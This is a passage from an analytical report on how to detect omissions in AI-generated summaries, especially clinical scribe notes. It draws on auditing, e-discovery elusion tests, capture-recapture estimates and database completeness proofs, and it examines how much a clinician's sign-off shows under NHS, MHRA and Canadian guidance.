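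The same model made the fact lists for the benchmark and for the pipeline, so a kind of fact that it never lists would be missing from both, and the omission wouldn't lower the pipeline's score. The simple method with 62 facts used a different model for its lists and did about as well in paired discrimination, which makes a large shared gap less likely. Real notes provide a weaker check, because the model that made the pipeline's lists also proposed the census's candidate errors. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with an omission verified by the census, and in 34 of them a flag named that omission. Two lists can be used to estimate how many facts both missed only if their makers didn't tend to miss the same kinds of facts.

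## How do auditors, lawyers, software inspectors and databases test for what is missing?

Auditors, lawyers, software inspectors and database designers had to test for missing items long before LLMs wrote summaries. Their methods all use evidence from outside the output being tested and require a fixed collection to test it against. The auditors' and lawyers' methods apply fairly well to AI summaries of a fixed source. The software inspectors' method tends to underestimate how much AI reviewers miss, and the database method works only when an exact rule determines what belongs in the result.

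### Auditors work in two directions

Auditors test separate "assertions" about a company's accounts, two of which correspond to fabrications and omissions. According to ACCA, a professional body for accountants, "occurrence" means that the recorded transactions happened and belong to the company, and "completeness" means that the company recorded every transaction it should have.

To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries in the ledger, the company's record of its transactions, and looks for the document behind each one. To test completeness, she starts with documents and looks for the matching ledger entries.

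Suppose a bakery's ledger lists 80 unpaid bills on 31 December. The auditor picks 20 and finds a genuine invoice for each, so she has no sign of invented debts. But even checking all 80 would not reveal a bill the bakery never recorded. The audit software company Fieldguide explains that the sample for a completeness test has to come from outside the ledger, usually from payments made after the year ended.

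The auditor therefore takes the bakery's 30 largest payments from January and February and checks what each one was for. Eighteen were for goods or work that the bakery received before the end of December, so the ledger should list them as debts. It lists 17 but omits a $12,000 oven repair done on 20 December, so the bakery understated its debts by that amount.

Auditors call this a search for unrecorded liabilities. An auditing textbook from McGraw Hill adds other steps, such as going through purchase orders, delivery records and invoices that the company has not matched with each other. The auditor can also ask suppliers what the company owes them. This includes suppliers with a balance of zero, because the bakery's ledger would show a zero balance for the oven repairer if it left out the repairer's only bill.

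In a review of common audit failings, ACCA describes auditors who skip an item because its recorded value is small, without asking what the company might have left out. It advises that completeness testing has to consider "what's not there, rather than what is".

The search works only if a missing debt leaves a trace somewhere else. If the bakery has lost the paperwork for the repair and pays for it in July, an auditor who stops at February won't find it. Missing cash sales are even harder to find, because a customer who buys a loaf may leave no document. For revenue, AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, part of the Australian auditing standards, suggests that testing the company's controls may be the best way to check completeness, while checking the transactions themselves may suit occurrence better. Numbered receipts are one such control. If the ledger contains receipts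 310 and 312 but not 311, the auditor knows that something is missing.

In the United States, the main standards are AS 1105, on audit evidence, and AS 2301, on how auditors respond to risks. The PCAOB, which regulates audits of public companies, has amended both for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, because auditors now use software to analyze transactions. Such software can check every entry in a ledger, but this still tests only whether the recorded transactions occurred. According to the Federal Register (2024) notice, the amendments also require auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that the company passes to them electronically. For example, a bank statement is good evidence of missing payments only if nobody has removed a payment from it.

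### Lawyers sample the discarded pile

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over its relevant documents, which can be scattered among hundreds of thousands of emails. Lawyers use search terms or software to select documents for review and set the rest aside. The share of relevant documents in this discarded pile is the elusion rate. In an elusion test, somebody reads a random sample of the pile to estimate that rate, which then gives an estimate of recall:

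- missed documents = elusion rate × documents in the discarded pile
- recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + missed documents)

Suppose the lawyers have found 10,000 relevant documents, and a sample of 2,400 from the discarded pile contains 12 more. The elusion rate is 0.5%, which sounds reassuring, but recall depends on the size of the pile:

| Documents in the discarded pile | Missed documents | Recall |
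|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 | 95% |
| 500,000 | 2,500 | 80% |
| 5,000,000 | 25,000 | 29% |

The law firm Sidley describes *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), a patent dispute over a neck fan. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of about 660,000 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. That is an elusion rate of only 0.08%, but it implies about 530 missed documents. A further search of the discarded documents found 28 relevant ones, none of which had been in the sample.

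The special master overseeing the dispute thought this cast doubt on the elusion test. But the sample covered only 0.36% of the pile, so even a random sample would have missed all 28 documents about nine times in ten. Finding 28 missed documents is also consistent with an estimate of 530. The test's weakness was that its estimate was imprecise. With two relevant documents in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 missed documents to about 2,000.

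Lawyers habitually use samples of this size. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, which gives a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, point out that the margin is 2% of the whole pile, which for Deal Genius would be 13,200 documents, 25 times the estimated number missed. They calculate that even if a sample of 1,600 contains nothing relevant, the elusion rate could be as high as 0.23%, or about 1,500 documents in a pile of 660,000.

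Reviewers can also reject relevant documents that the software selected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can therefore overestimate recall, because it covers only the documents the software discarded. In the example with 500,000 documents, if reviewers had wrongly rejected another 2,500, recall would be 67%, not 80%. Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling 400 documents that the lawyers handed over, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. Someone then judges all 2,400 in mixed order, without knowing which group each came from.

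Without such a test, people can badly overestimate how much they have found. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had only 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake high precision for high recall. A doctor who finds every claim in an AI note correct could likewise wrongly assume that the note is complete.

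### Whose idea of relevance?

An elusion test also depends on the person who reads the sample. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed a trial that used 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. An expert had read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, a generative AI tool had a recall of 87.7%, compared with 64.4% for a process in which older software selected documents and junior lawyers made the final decisions.

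But the junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no process that gave them the final decision could find much more than 66%. When Cormack and Grossman left out the lawyers' decisions, the older software found 97.2% of the relevant documents, but it selected about three quarters of the collection to do so. When they applied the lawyers' decisions to both tools, the older software found 64% and the AI tool 59.5%. Most of the original gap therefore came from disagreement about relevance. Cormack and Grossman have patented a competing method, which also did well in their comparison, but the 34% figure doesn't depend on that method.

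### Software inspectors compare two reviewers

Software inspectors read code and design documents to find defects, and they want to know how many they have overlooked. They use capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Two reviewers inspect the same document separately. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is:

- *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

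Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects, another finds 15, and 10 defects are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds, so the 20 defects that reviewer found are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25 different defects, so an estimated five remain undetected.

According to Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, the mathematician Pólya suggested in 1975 that proofreaders estimate the total number of errors, *N*, as *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors found by each of two reviewers and *m* is the number found by both. If the reviewers find shares *p* and *q* of all the errors, then *n*₁ is about *pN* and *n*₂ is about *qN*. If they work independently, *m* is about *pqN*, so *n*₁*n*₂/*m* is about *N*.

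Independence in this sense requires more than keeping the reviewers apart. If some defects are hard for everyone to find, both reviewers will tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a program has 50 easy defects, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 20% chance of finding:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the program | 50 | 50 | 100 |
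| Found by each reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Found by at least one | 48 | 18 | 66 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74 defects. The reviewers would think eight remain, when 34 actually do. If neither reviewer could find any of the hard defects, the estimate would fall to 50, and they would conclude they had found nearly everything.

An experiment shows how large this bias can be with AI reviewers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had language models review 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. A new session of the model that had written the pieces found 56 errors, and a model from another company found 64. Both reviews caught 35 of the same errors, so the formula estimates a total of about 102. Together the reviews found 85 different errors, so the estimate implies that they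 missed about 17, but they missed 65.

Both models caught factual errors far more often than missing functions. Across its sessions, the model that had written the texts caught 48% of factual errors and 19% of missing functions. The other company's model, when it also saw the original request, caught 58% and 21%. The exact figures are uncertain because a program matched the models' findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. Song also could not verify the records of the first model's reviews against its raw output.

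Adding more AI reviewers may not help much if they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at about 3.5 independent ones and finds that using different model families does not remove the shared errors. Neither study asked the models to find omissions, but models that share errors of judgement may well miss the same omissions.

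*Context Engineering* (2026) applies capture-recapture to AI-assisted work. One reviewer found no errors and the other found 12, including false citations and faulty arithmetic. Because the reviewers had no findings in common, the standard formula would divide by zero, so the paper uses a corrected version, (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1, which gives an estimate of 12 errors in total. This implies that the second reviewer missed nothing, but a reviewer who finds nothing provides no test of the other, and the estimate would still be 12 if both had overlooked a hundred errors.

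The recovery test of fact lists described earlier shows the same problem. The two sets of lists shared 646 facts, with 4 only on the original lists and 13 important ones only on the model's. Fox and colleagues describe the 13 as mostly advice on when to seek further help and symptoms the patient didn't have. The formula gives an estimate of 4 × 13 ÷ 646, or about 0.1, facts missing from both sets, though this is approximate because the 13 come from a slightly larger set of consultations. Such a low estimate would be excellent evidence of completeness if the gaps in the two sets were independent, which is doubtful if language models wrote both.

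Inspectors know about these problems. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says usable estimates need at least four inspectors, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method for defects that differ in difficulty and testers who differ in skill. Another option is to treat the result only as a warning. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses two automated searches to estimate that a sample contained 91 markets of a certain kind, but does not present this as the true total because the researchers expected the searches to miss some of the same markets.

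### Databases sign the gaps

Companies often store data on servers that someone else runs. When a customer searches the data, the server could leave records out, by accident or to save work. *Verifying the Correctness of Analytic Query Results* (2020) distinguishes two properties of a correct result. It is sound if every record in it comes from the original database and matches the query, and complete if it contains all such records.

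A digital signature on each record shows that the record is genuine, but not that the server returned every record. According to *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases* (2018), an early signature-based method had this weakness, and later researchers overcame it by chaining the signatures together. *Verifying Search Results Over Web Collections* (2012) cites a 2005 paper by Pang, Jain, Ramamritham and Tan that also proposed a way to verify completeness.

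In a simple version of the chain, the data's owner sorts the records and signs each pair of neighbours. Suppose the sorted values are 3, 6, 7, 8 and 12. The owner signs the pairs (3, 6), (6, 7), (7, 8) and (8, 12) and gives the records and signatures to the server. A customer then asks for all values from 5 to 8, a query taken from *EVeCA* (2024). The server returns 6, 7 and 8 with all four signed pairs, which form an unbroken chain from below 5 to above 8.

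To hide the 7, the server would need a signed pair (6, 8), which the owner never made and the server can't forge. If the server dropped the 8 from the end, the chain would stop at 7, and the customer would know that it hadn't reached the end of the range. The chain can also prove that a result should be empty. If the customer asks for values from 9 to 11, the owner's signature on the pair (8, 12) shows that no values lie between them.

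A Merkle tree does the same job with a single signature. A hash function turns each record into a short code, or hash, that changes if the record does. As *AuthPDB* (2018) explains, the owner hashes the records, joins the hashes in groups and hashes each group, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose there are four records and the server returns the middle two, along with the hashes of the outer two. The customer uses these to recalculate the root. If the result matches the owner's root, the returned records are genuine and in their original positions. To prove completeness, the server also includes the record on either side of the requested range, as in the chain.

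These proofs need an exact query, such as "all values between 5 and 8", because the computer has to decide whether each value is in the range and the owner has to sort the table by that value. They don't work for a query like "everything clinically important" because the owner has no order to sort by.

They also need a dataset that a trusted party has committed to in advance. If the owner forgot to enter a 5, the server can still prove that 6, 7 and 8 are the complete result, because the proof covers only the table that the owner signed. In *EVeCA*, the server itself publishes the root, so the root can't be assumed to be trustworthy, and the system adds a separate procedure to catch servers that keep incomplete data.

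### Which methods work for AI summaries?

| Method | Outside evidence | What must be fixed in advance | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit for completeness | Later payments, invoices and suppliers' records | The company and the accounting period | Missing items leave a trace |
| Elusion test | A sample of discarded documents | The collection of documents | The reader's idea of relevance is the right one |
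| Capture-recapture | A second reviewer's findings | The document under review | Reviewers don't miss the same things |
| Completeness proof | The owner's signatures | The signed table and the query | The table is complete and the query exact |

The signed pairs are an example of what Chen and colleagues call a "coverage certificate". Without one, a reviewer must check every candidate to certify that a set is complete.

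An auditor's completeness test is easy to apply to the phone call about the cough. Someone listens for every drug and allergy in the recording, then looks for each one in the note. Later events can also reveal omissions, as later payments do in an audit. If a pharmacist rings a month afterwards because a new prescription conflicts with the woman's penicillin allergy, the surgery can check whether she mentioned it in the call. The recording is better evidence than the AI scribe's transcript, because if the software misheard "penicillin", the allergy could be missing from both the transcript and the note. Auditors face a similar problem when a company gives them its bank statement, since it could have removed a payment first.

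The elusion test can also be adapted to summaries by treating everything in the source that the summary doesn't reflect as the discarded pile. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 AI notes, and each leaves out 60 sentences of its transcript. A clinician reads 600 of the 60,000 omitted sentences at random and decides that six belonged in the notes. The elusion rate is 1%, so the notes are missing about 600 sentences they should contain, or 0.6 per note.

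Such a sample can easily miss a rare and dangerous omission. If five of the 60,000 sentences mentioned drug allergies that should have been in the notes, a sample of 600 would have about a 95% chance of containing none of them. As in the Deal Genius dispute, a targeted search for words such as "allergic" is more likely to find them.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) used a related check on an LLM that screened research papers for a review. A person who didn't know the LLM's decisions screened a random sample of 322 records and considered 53 relevant. The LLM had excluded two of those 53 (3.8%). With so few relevant records, the true exclusion rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 13%.

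When relevance is a matter of judgement, a hospital can still use the auditors' and lawyers' methods, but the result holds only for the person who made the judgement. Capture-recapture also becomes harder to interpret, because differences of opinion make its estimate too high. If two clinicians each report ten omissions and share only two because they disagree about what a note needs, the formula gives a total of 50. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so nobody can tell whether the final figure is too high or too low.

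A completeness proof could cover an earlier step in producing a summary, but it can't show that the summary contains everything important. A hospital could prove that its software retrieved every entry coded as an allergy in a patient's record. Because "the top 100" is an exact query on a fixed table, the hospital could also prove that the software checked the 100 sentences OmitEHR had ranked highest, but not that the ranking was right.

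Advice from a chatbot has no fixed collection to sample, but researchers have tried to estimate what is missing by asking the same question many times. They use a version of capture-recapture that counts the items that appear in only one answer (*f*₁) and in exactly two (*f*₂):

- unseen items = *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that estimates of this kind worked well in simulations of document review, where the collection is fixed. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies similar estimators to the brands and websites in a model's repeated answers, but does not claim to list everything the model could produce. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) likewise estimates only what its own sampling process has not yet drawn.

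Suppose the woman asks a chatbot about her cough 20 times. Six pieces of advice each appear in only one answer and three appear in exactly two, so the formula predicts about six more that the chatbot hasn't given yet. If the chatbot would never ask about allergies, however often she repeated the question, the six don't include that omission.

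## What does a reviewer's signature establish about completeness?

A signature on an AI-written note establishes who is responsible for it. It is much weaker evidence that the note is complete, because most sign-off rules require the signer to read the draft but not to compare it with the conversation. A doctor using an AI scribe typically reads the draft, corrects whatever seems wrong and saves the note to the patient's record, where other doctors treat it as the signer's own.

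### What do the rules ask signers to do?

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, sets out the current English rules on checking. Whoever uses the scribe is "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record. Users must check the notes every time, soon enough for "a meaningful review", and correct any inaccuracies before filing the notes. NHS England leaves further checks to their discretion and gives one example, a translated consultation, where someone who speaks the other language may need to confirm the translation. Otherwise a doctor can comply without replaying the recording or opening the transcript.

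NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a separate document for organizations that adopt scribes, deals with omissions more directly. The July 2026 version lists "missing critical information" among the clinical hazards and automation bias among the risks. Organizations must ensure that users "review and approve" outputs and must keep auditing their clinical notes. They can also ask a supplier whether users can see the transcript once the summary is finished, but the document doesn't require users to read it.

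NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders, makes users responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" AI output. The letter doesn't specify what users should validate the output against, though validating sounds stricter than reading.

Canadian regulators mention completeness more explicitly. CHCPBC's *Using a digital scribe for documentation* (2026), written for physical therapists in British Columbia, makes the therapist accountable for the "quality, accuracy, and comprehensiveness" of the record. Therapists have to edit the draft until it meets the college's standard for records, so they have a criterion that doesn't come from the draft itself. But a general standard can only list kinds of entry, such as a treatment plan, not what a particular patient said. The instruction on review doesn't mention the recording.

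Other advice makes doctors responsible for completeness but tells them to look for false statements. In *Using AI scribes in your practice* (2024), Ontario's medical regulator, the CPSO, held doctors responsible for a "complete and accurate representation" of the encounter but told them to review the draft "for accuracy". *AI Scribes* (2023, revised December 2025), from the CMPA, an association that advises Canadian doctors on legal risk, notes that regulators require a review for both accuracy and completeness, but the reasons it gives for reviewing a scribe's note are hallucinations, misinterpretations and bias. In the United States, the AAFP, an association of family physicians, also advises members to review notes "for accuracy" because AI programs can hallucinate. Doctors Manitoba's *AI scribe reminder* tells physicians to "take a sec to double check" their notes, but comparing a note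 with the consultation takes longer than that.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, this rule applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

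Even where Article 14 applies, its duty of awareness doesn't require anyone to compare an output with its source. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how difficult this duty is to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context of its use cause the bias. For example, a doctor who knows about automation bias may still have only a minute to review each note.

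The source may also be deleted after sign-off. NHS England allows an organization to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as "accurate and adequate for its purposes", unless the organization needs them to monitor the tool. According to CMPA, guidance from Quebec's medical regulator suggests that doctors should destroy both after finalizing the entry, but most Canadian regulators don't address the question.

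Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy, but then nobody can compare the signed note with what people said. If the doctor deletes the recording of the call about the cough, a later reader can't use it to check "Chest clear on examination" or discover the missing allergy.

### Responsibility and evidence

NHS England suggests ending an AI-drafted letter with a statement that a professional has reviewed it and "takes responsibility for the content". The statement assigns responsibility, so a patient or colleague knows whom to ask about a mistake, even if the doctor signed without reading the letter. The statement is also supposed to be evidence that the letter is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many errors the review catches.

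Suppose a scribe drafts 1,000 notes, and 300 of them each lack one important fact. Doctors catch 30% of these omissions, about the same share as the physicians in the small planted-error study. They restore the fact in 90 notes and sign all 1,000, so 210 signed notes still have an important omission. In general:

- share of signed notes with an omission = share of drafts with an omission × (1 − catch rate)

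| Catch rate | Notes corrected | Signed notes with an important omission | Chance that a signed note has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 70% |
| 10% | 30 | 270 | 73% |
| 30% | 90 | 210 | 79% |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 85% |
| 70% | 210 | 90 | 91% |
| 90% | 270 | 30 | 97% |

If doctors catch 30% of omissions, a doctor's signature should raise a later reader's confidence that the note is complete from 70% to only 79%. Doctors would have to catch 83% of omissions for the reader to be 95% confident.

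The whole gain comes from the 90 corrections. The signature doesn't help the reader tell complete notes from incomplete ones, because it appears on all 1,000, including the 210 that lack something. The signature would be more informative if doctors sometimes refused to sign, but every consultation needs a note, so they correct what they notice and sign every note.

A better scribe can improve signed notes more than better reviewing does. At the omission rate Fox and colleagues found in their census, 154 of the 1,000 drafts would have an omission, and 108 would still have one after a review that caught 30%. That is fewer than the 150 left when doctors catch half of the omissions in the worse scribe's notes.

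The table rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that each flawed draft lacks only one important fact. If all 300 lacked two, and doctors had an independent 30% chance of catching each, they would complete only 27 notes and leave 273 incomplete. The second assumption is that doctors never delete an important fact while editing.

The risk is usually much smaller when the next doctor needs only one particular fact. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients mentioned a drug allergy and the drafts left out ten of them. Before review, 910 notes would mention no allergy, and ten of those patients (1.1%) would have one. If doctors restored three, the risk would fall to 0.8%. The next doctor can usually trust a note that mentions no allergy, but mostly because few patients have one, and the signature adds little.

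### Was the signer there?

A doctor who took part in the consultation can check the draft against his memory, an independent fact list that can include things the scribe never heard. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial with 100 clinicians at an Australian hospital service. One doctor still had to add parts to the notes because "I don't necessarily say everything". Another explained that patients hear only the general findings of a scan, while their family doctor would want more precise terms. Comparing the note with even a perfect recording would not reveal these omissions.

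This memory fades, however. The doctor who had to add parts to the notes also found an unexpected passage in one of them and couldn't tell whether the events in it had happened. Unable to recall the whole consultation, the doctor ended up "just trusting what it wrote down". The doctor at least had a reason to question the passage, but would have had no such cue for a missing fact.

Delay could therefore matter a great deal. If the doctors in the example caught 60% of omissions straight after a consultation but only 20% at the end of the week, waiting would leave another 120 incomplete notes in every 1,000. NHS England requires a timely review but doesn't set a limit in hours.

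Scribes may also change what doctors remember. In the survey by Memon and colleagues, 79% of the 43 respondents reported better consultations because they could focus more on the patient. That focus may help them remember what the patient said. But a doctor who no longer takes notes has no notes of their own to compare with the draft.

A signer who knows the case only through the summary has no independent list of what it should include. She might be a consultant signing a discharge letter for a patient she has never met, or a manager approving an AI summary of 40 reports she hasn't read. She can notice clues in the text, such as an empty heading, but so can any later reader with the same training. That reader therefore learns from the signature only that someone else looked at the same text and noticed nothing missing. Opening the source would give the signer more evidence, but it would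 take the time that the summary was supposed to save.

The patient was also at the consultation and can sometimes find what the doctor missed. Healthwatch England, a patient advocacy body, found that patients have caught errors in AI-written records, including missing instructions for repeat prescriptions, according to Digital Trends. Patients in the UK have a right to ask for incomplete data to be corrected. But they have to read the record first, and they may not know which parts of what they said another doctor would need.

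### Why edits and approvals don't measure what was missed

Abridge, which makes AI scribes, monitors doctors' edits, star ratings and written comments after it releases a model, according to a KFF Health News report carried by HealthDay (2026). This feedback reflects only what doctors notice. A doctor who overlooks an omission won't correct it and may still give the note five stars.

Two scribes can get the same number of edits even if one omits far more than the other. The scribe in the example omits an important fact from 300 notes, and doctors restore 90 of these facts. A better scribe might omit an important fact from 90 notes, and more careful doctors might restore all 90. The company would count 90 additions in both cases, although 210 omissions remain in the first and none in the second.

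A fall in edits is just as hard to interpret. If the first group of doctors became less careful and caught only 10% of the omissions, additions would drop from 90 to 30, and the scribe would seem to have improved. *Using AI medical scribes*, published by the US liability insurer TMLT, warns that doctors who grow used to AI notes may spend less time reviewing them and assume that the scribe captured the important information.

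Memon and colleagues used the overlap between drafts and final notes as a measure of how much editing the drafts needed. They compared 21 pairs using ROUGE-1, a score based on the words that two texts share:

- overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the draft + words in the final note)

The score counts words, and it averaged 58%. That doesn't mean doctors left 58% of the notes unchanged, although the summary of the trial describes the figure as the share of scribe outputs they accepted "without modification".

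The overlap also doesn't show whether an edit was important. For the invented 34-word note about the cough, the overlap between draft and final note is 96% if the doctor adds "Allergic to penicillin" and 94% if he instead deletes "Works as a librarian", so removing a harmless detail counts as the larger change. If he signs the note without reading it, the overlap is 100%.

In Memon and colleagues' example, a doctor's final plan leaves out a line from the scribe's draft about a scheduled colonoscopy and adds a daily dose of amoxicillin until surgery. The two versions overlap by 62%, but this figure doesn't show whether the scribe omitted the amoxicillin or the doctor never mentioned it aloud. Overlap was lower in specialties that rely heavily on a patient's history, and doctors said this was because they added details from older records. Much of the editing in those specialties may therefore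 have had nothing to do with the scribe's errors.

Edits can still reveal patterns. If doctors keep adding allergies to a scribe's drafts, the company has good reason to suspect that the scribe omits them. The additions also give a minimum number of omissions, though not a maximum, once somebody has excluded changes of style and facts the scribe never heard.

### Is human review an adequate safeguard?

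The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medical devices, relies heavily on clinicians' review. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only summarizes conversations is not a medical device. Classification depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, but in all five of the MHRA's examples of products that aren't devices, the output goes to a clinician for review.

The best argument for this reliance is that the doctor who signs usually knows the case. The doctor may remember a fact that nobody said aloud and add it to the note, which software can't do. The argument applies only when the signer took part in the consultation and reviews the note soon afterwards.

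Defenders can also point out that doctors omit things when they write notes unaided. Memon and colleagues compared 18 notes written by clinicians with AI notes of the same appointments. The clinicians' notes averaged 3.94 out of 5 for thoroughness, which included freedom from omissions, and the AI notes averaged 4.56. The sample was small, and a member of the project team scored the notes. More importantly, nobody had edited the AI notes before the comparison, so the result supports using an AI scribe but doesn't show that a doctor's review makes its notes more complete.

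Accountability is a separate reason to keep the signature. Patients need someone who can explain and correct the record, and a doctor who may face a complaint has a reason to read carefully. CMPA warns that a patient injured by an error in an unreviewed entry could complain or sue, and that scribe companies' terms often require physicians to take responsibility for every entry. But the risk of a complaint gives doctors less reason to check for omissions. A doctor faces a complaint about an omission only if someone discovers what is missing, which is harder after the recording is gone.

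Critics doubt that doctors have time for the review the rules assume. Safety researchers worry that clinicians might not be diligent about catching errors, according to HealthDay, and a doctor in the Australian trial said that "busy doctors don't check things". The doctor who had trusted an unfamiliar passage thought double-checking could take as long as writing the note. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, fears that employers will expect greater efficiency and leave doctors less protected time to review notes. She wants vendors to share the accountability.

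Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital group MedStar Health, told KFF Health News that "there is currently no safeguard in place" to vet scribe software at the US federal level. He also fears that existing protections for health software will weaken. The health department has proposed dropping requirements that developers test record systems on clinicians and disclose how AI tools work. Supporters argue that the old rules burdened developers and held back innovation.

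British doctors have made similar objections to the MHRA's decision. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that scribes determine "what is important enough to include", and that individual clinicians and hospitals will now bear more responsibility for omissions. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics also object that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

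The critics are right that a duty to review doesn't show how well anyone reviews. But their evidence for what busy doctors miss is mostly interviews and individual cases, and without review, even the omissions that doctors now catch would stay in the notes. The stronger criticism is that hospitals and regulators rely on review without measuring how much it catches. The MHRA calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction" and expects manufacturers to reduce risk through design first. By that principle, a scribe company should not rely on a notice telling doctors to check the note.

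### How could a signature tell readers more?

A hospital could measure its doctors' catch rate by deleting an important fact from occasional drafts and recording whether the doctor restores it. If doctors restored 30 of 100 deleted facts, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be about 22% to 40%. In the example, between about 180 and 235 signed notes would then have an omission. If one doctor restored three of ten, the interval would be 11% to 60%, so the test can measure a hospital's performance much more easily than an individual doctor's.

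The main drawback is the risk to patients. Software would have to put the fact back before the note entered the record, and if it failed, the hospital would have deliberately created a dangerous omission. Simulated consultations would avoid this risk, but doctors who know a consultation is simulated may check its note more carefully. The deleted facts would also have to resemble those that scribes actually omit, or the catch rate would not apply to ordinary notes.

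Doctors could instead write down the most important facts before they open the draft, while they still remember the patient. The doctor who took the call about the cough might write "asthma, penicillin, doxycycline" and then look for each in the note. This separates what he remembers from what the draft leads him to think about. It won't help with a fact he has already forgotten, and someone who wasn't there would have to go through the source first.

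At 30 seconds a patient, a doctor with 25 patients would spend 12.5 minutes a day on these lists. HealthDay cites a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used scribes most saved a little over half an hour of work a day, so the lists could take up to about two fifths of the time saved.

A hospital could also keep a random sample of recordings for an audit. If it kept 200 of the 1,000 recordings, without telling doctors which ones, a second clinician could compare them with the signed notes. If the clinician found important omissions in 42 notes, the estimated rate would be 21%, with a confidence interval of about 16% to 27%. The audit would take 38 hours at 11.4 minutes a note, the average review time in the study by Bedi and colleagues. The estimate would probably be too low, since the second clinician would miss some omissions too.

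NHS England already allows organizations to keep recordings to monitor a tool's safety and accuracy. But they would have to store the recordings securely, give copies to patients who ask, and note any known inaccuracies. They would also have to change the suggested explanation to patients, which promises that the recording will be deleted after the doctor has checked the notes, and some patients might then object to being recorded. BMJ Group explains that some scribes discard sound they treat as nonessential, so even a retained recording may be incomplete.

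The easiest change would be for signers to state on the document what they checked and how. CHCPBC already requires the record to name the software and its version. A doctor could add "Allergies and medicines checked against the recording; other content checked from memory the same day." A signer who was not present could write "Read for consistency; source not consulted." The next doctor would then know which facts someone had looked for.

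Software could fill in part of this statement by logging whether the signer opened the transcript. Doctors may dislike the monitoring, though, and opening a transcript doesn't prove that anyone read it. The software could also prompt the signer about required entries when they sign. The MHRA's examples of software that isn't a medical device include a product that presents "checks for potentially missing data".

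A specific statement also makes the signer easier to blame. If the allergy turns out to be missing, a doctor who wrote "checked against the recording" will look careless, and one who wrote "source not consulted" could have that held against them in a complaint. Doctors may therefore prefer vague wording, or paste the same detailed statement into every note. The hospital could detect false statements by comparing them with its sampled recordings, but only if it had kept the recordings.
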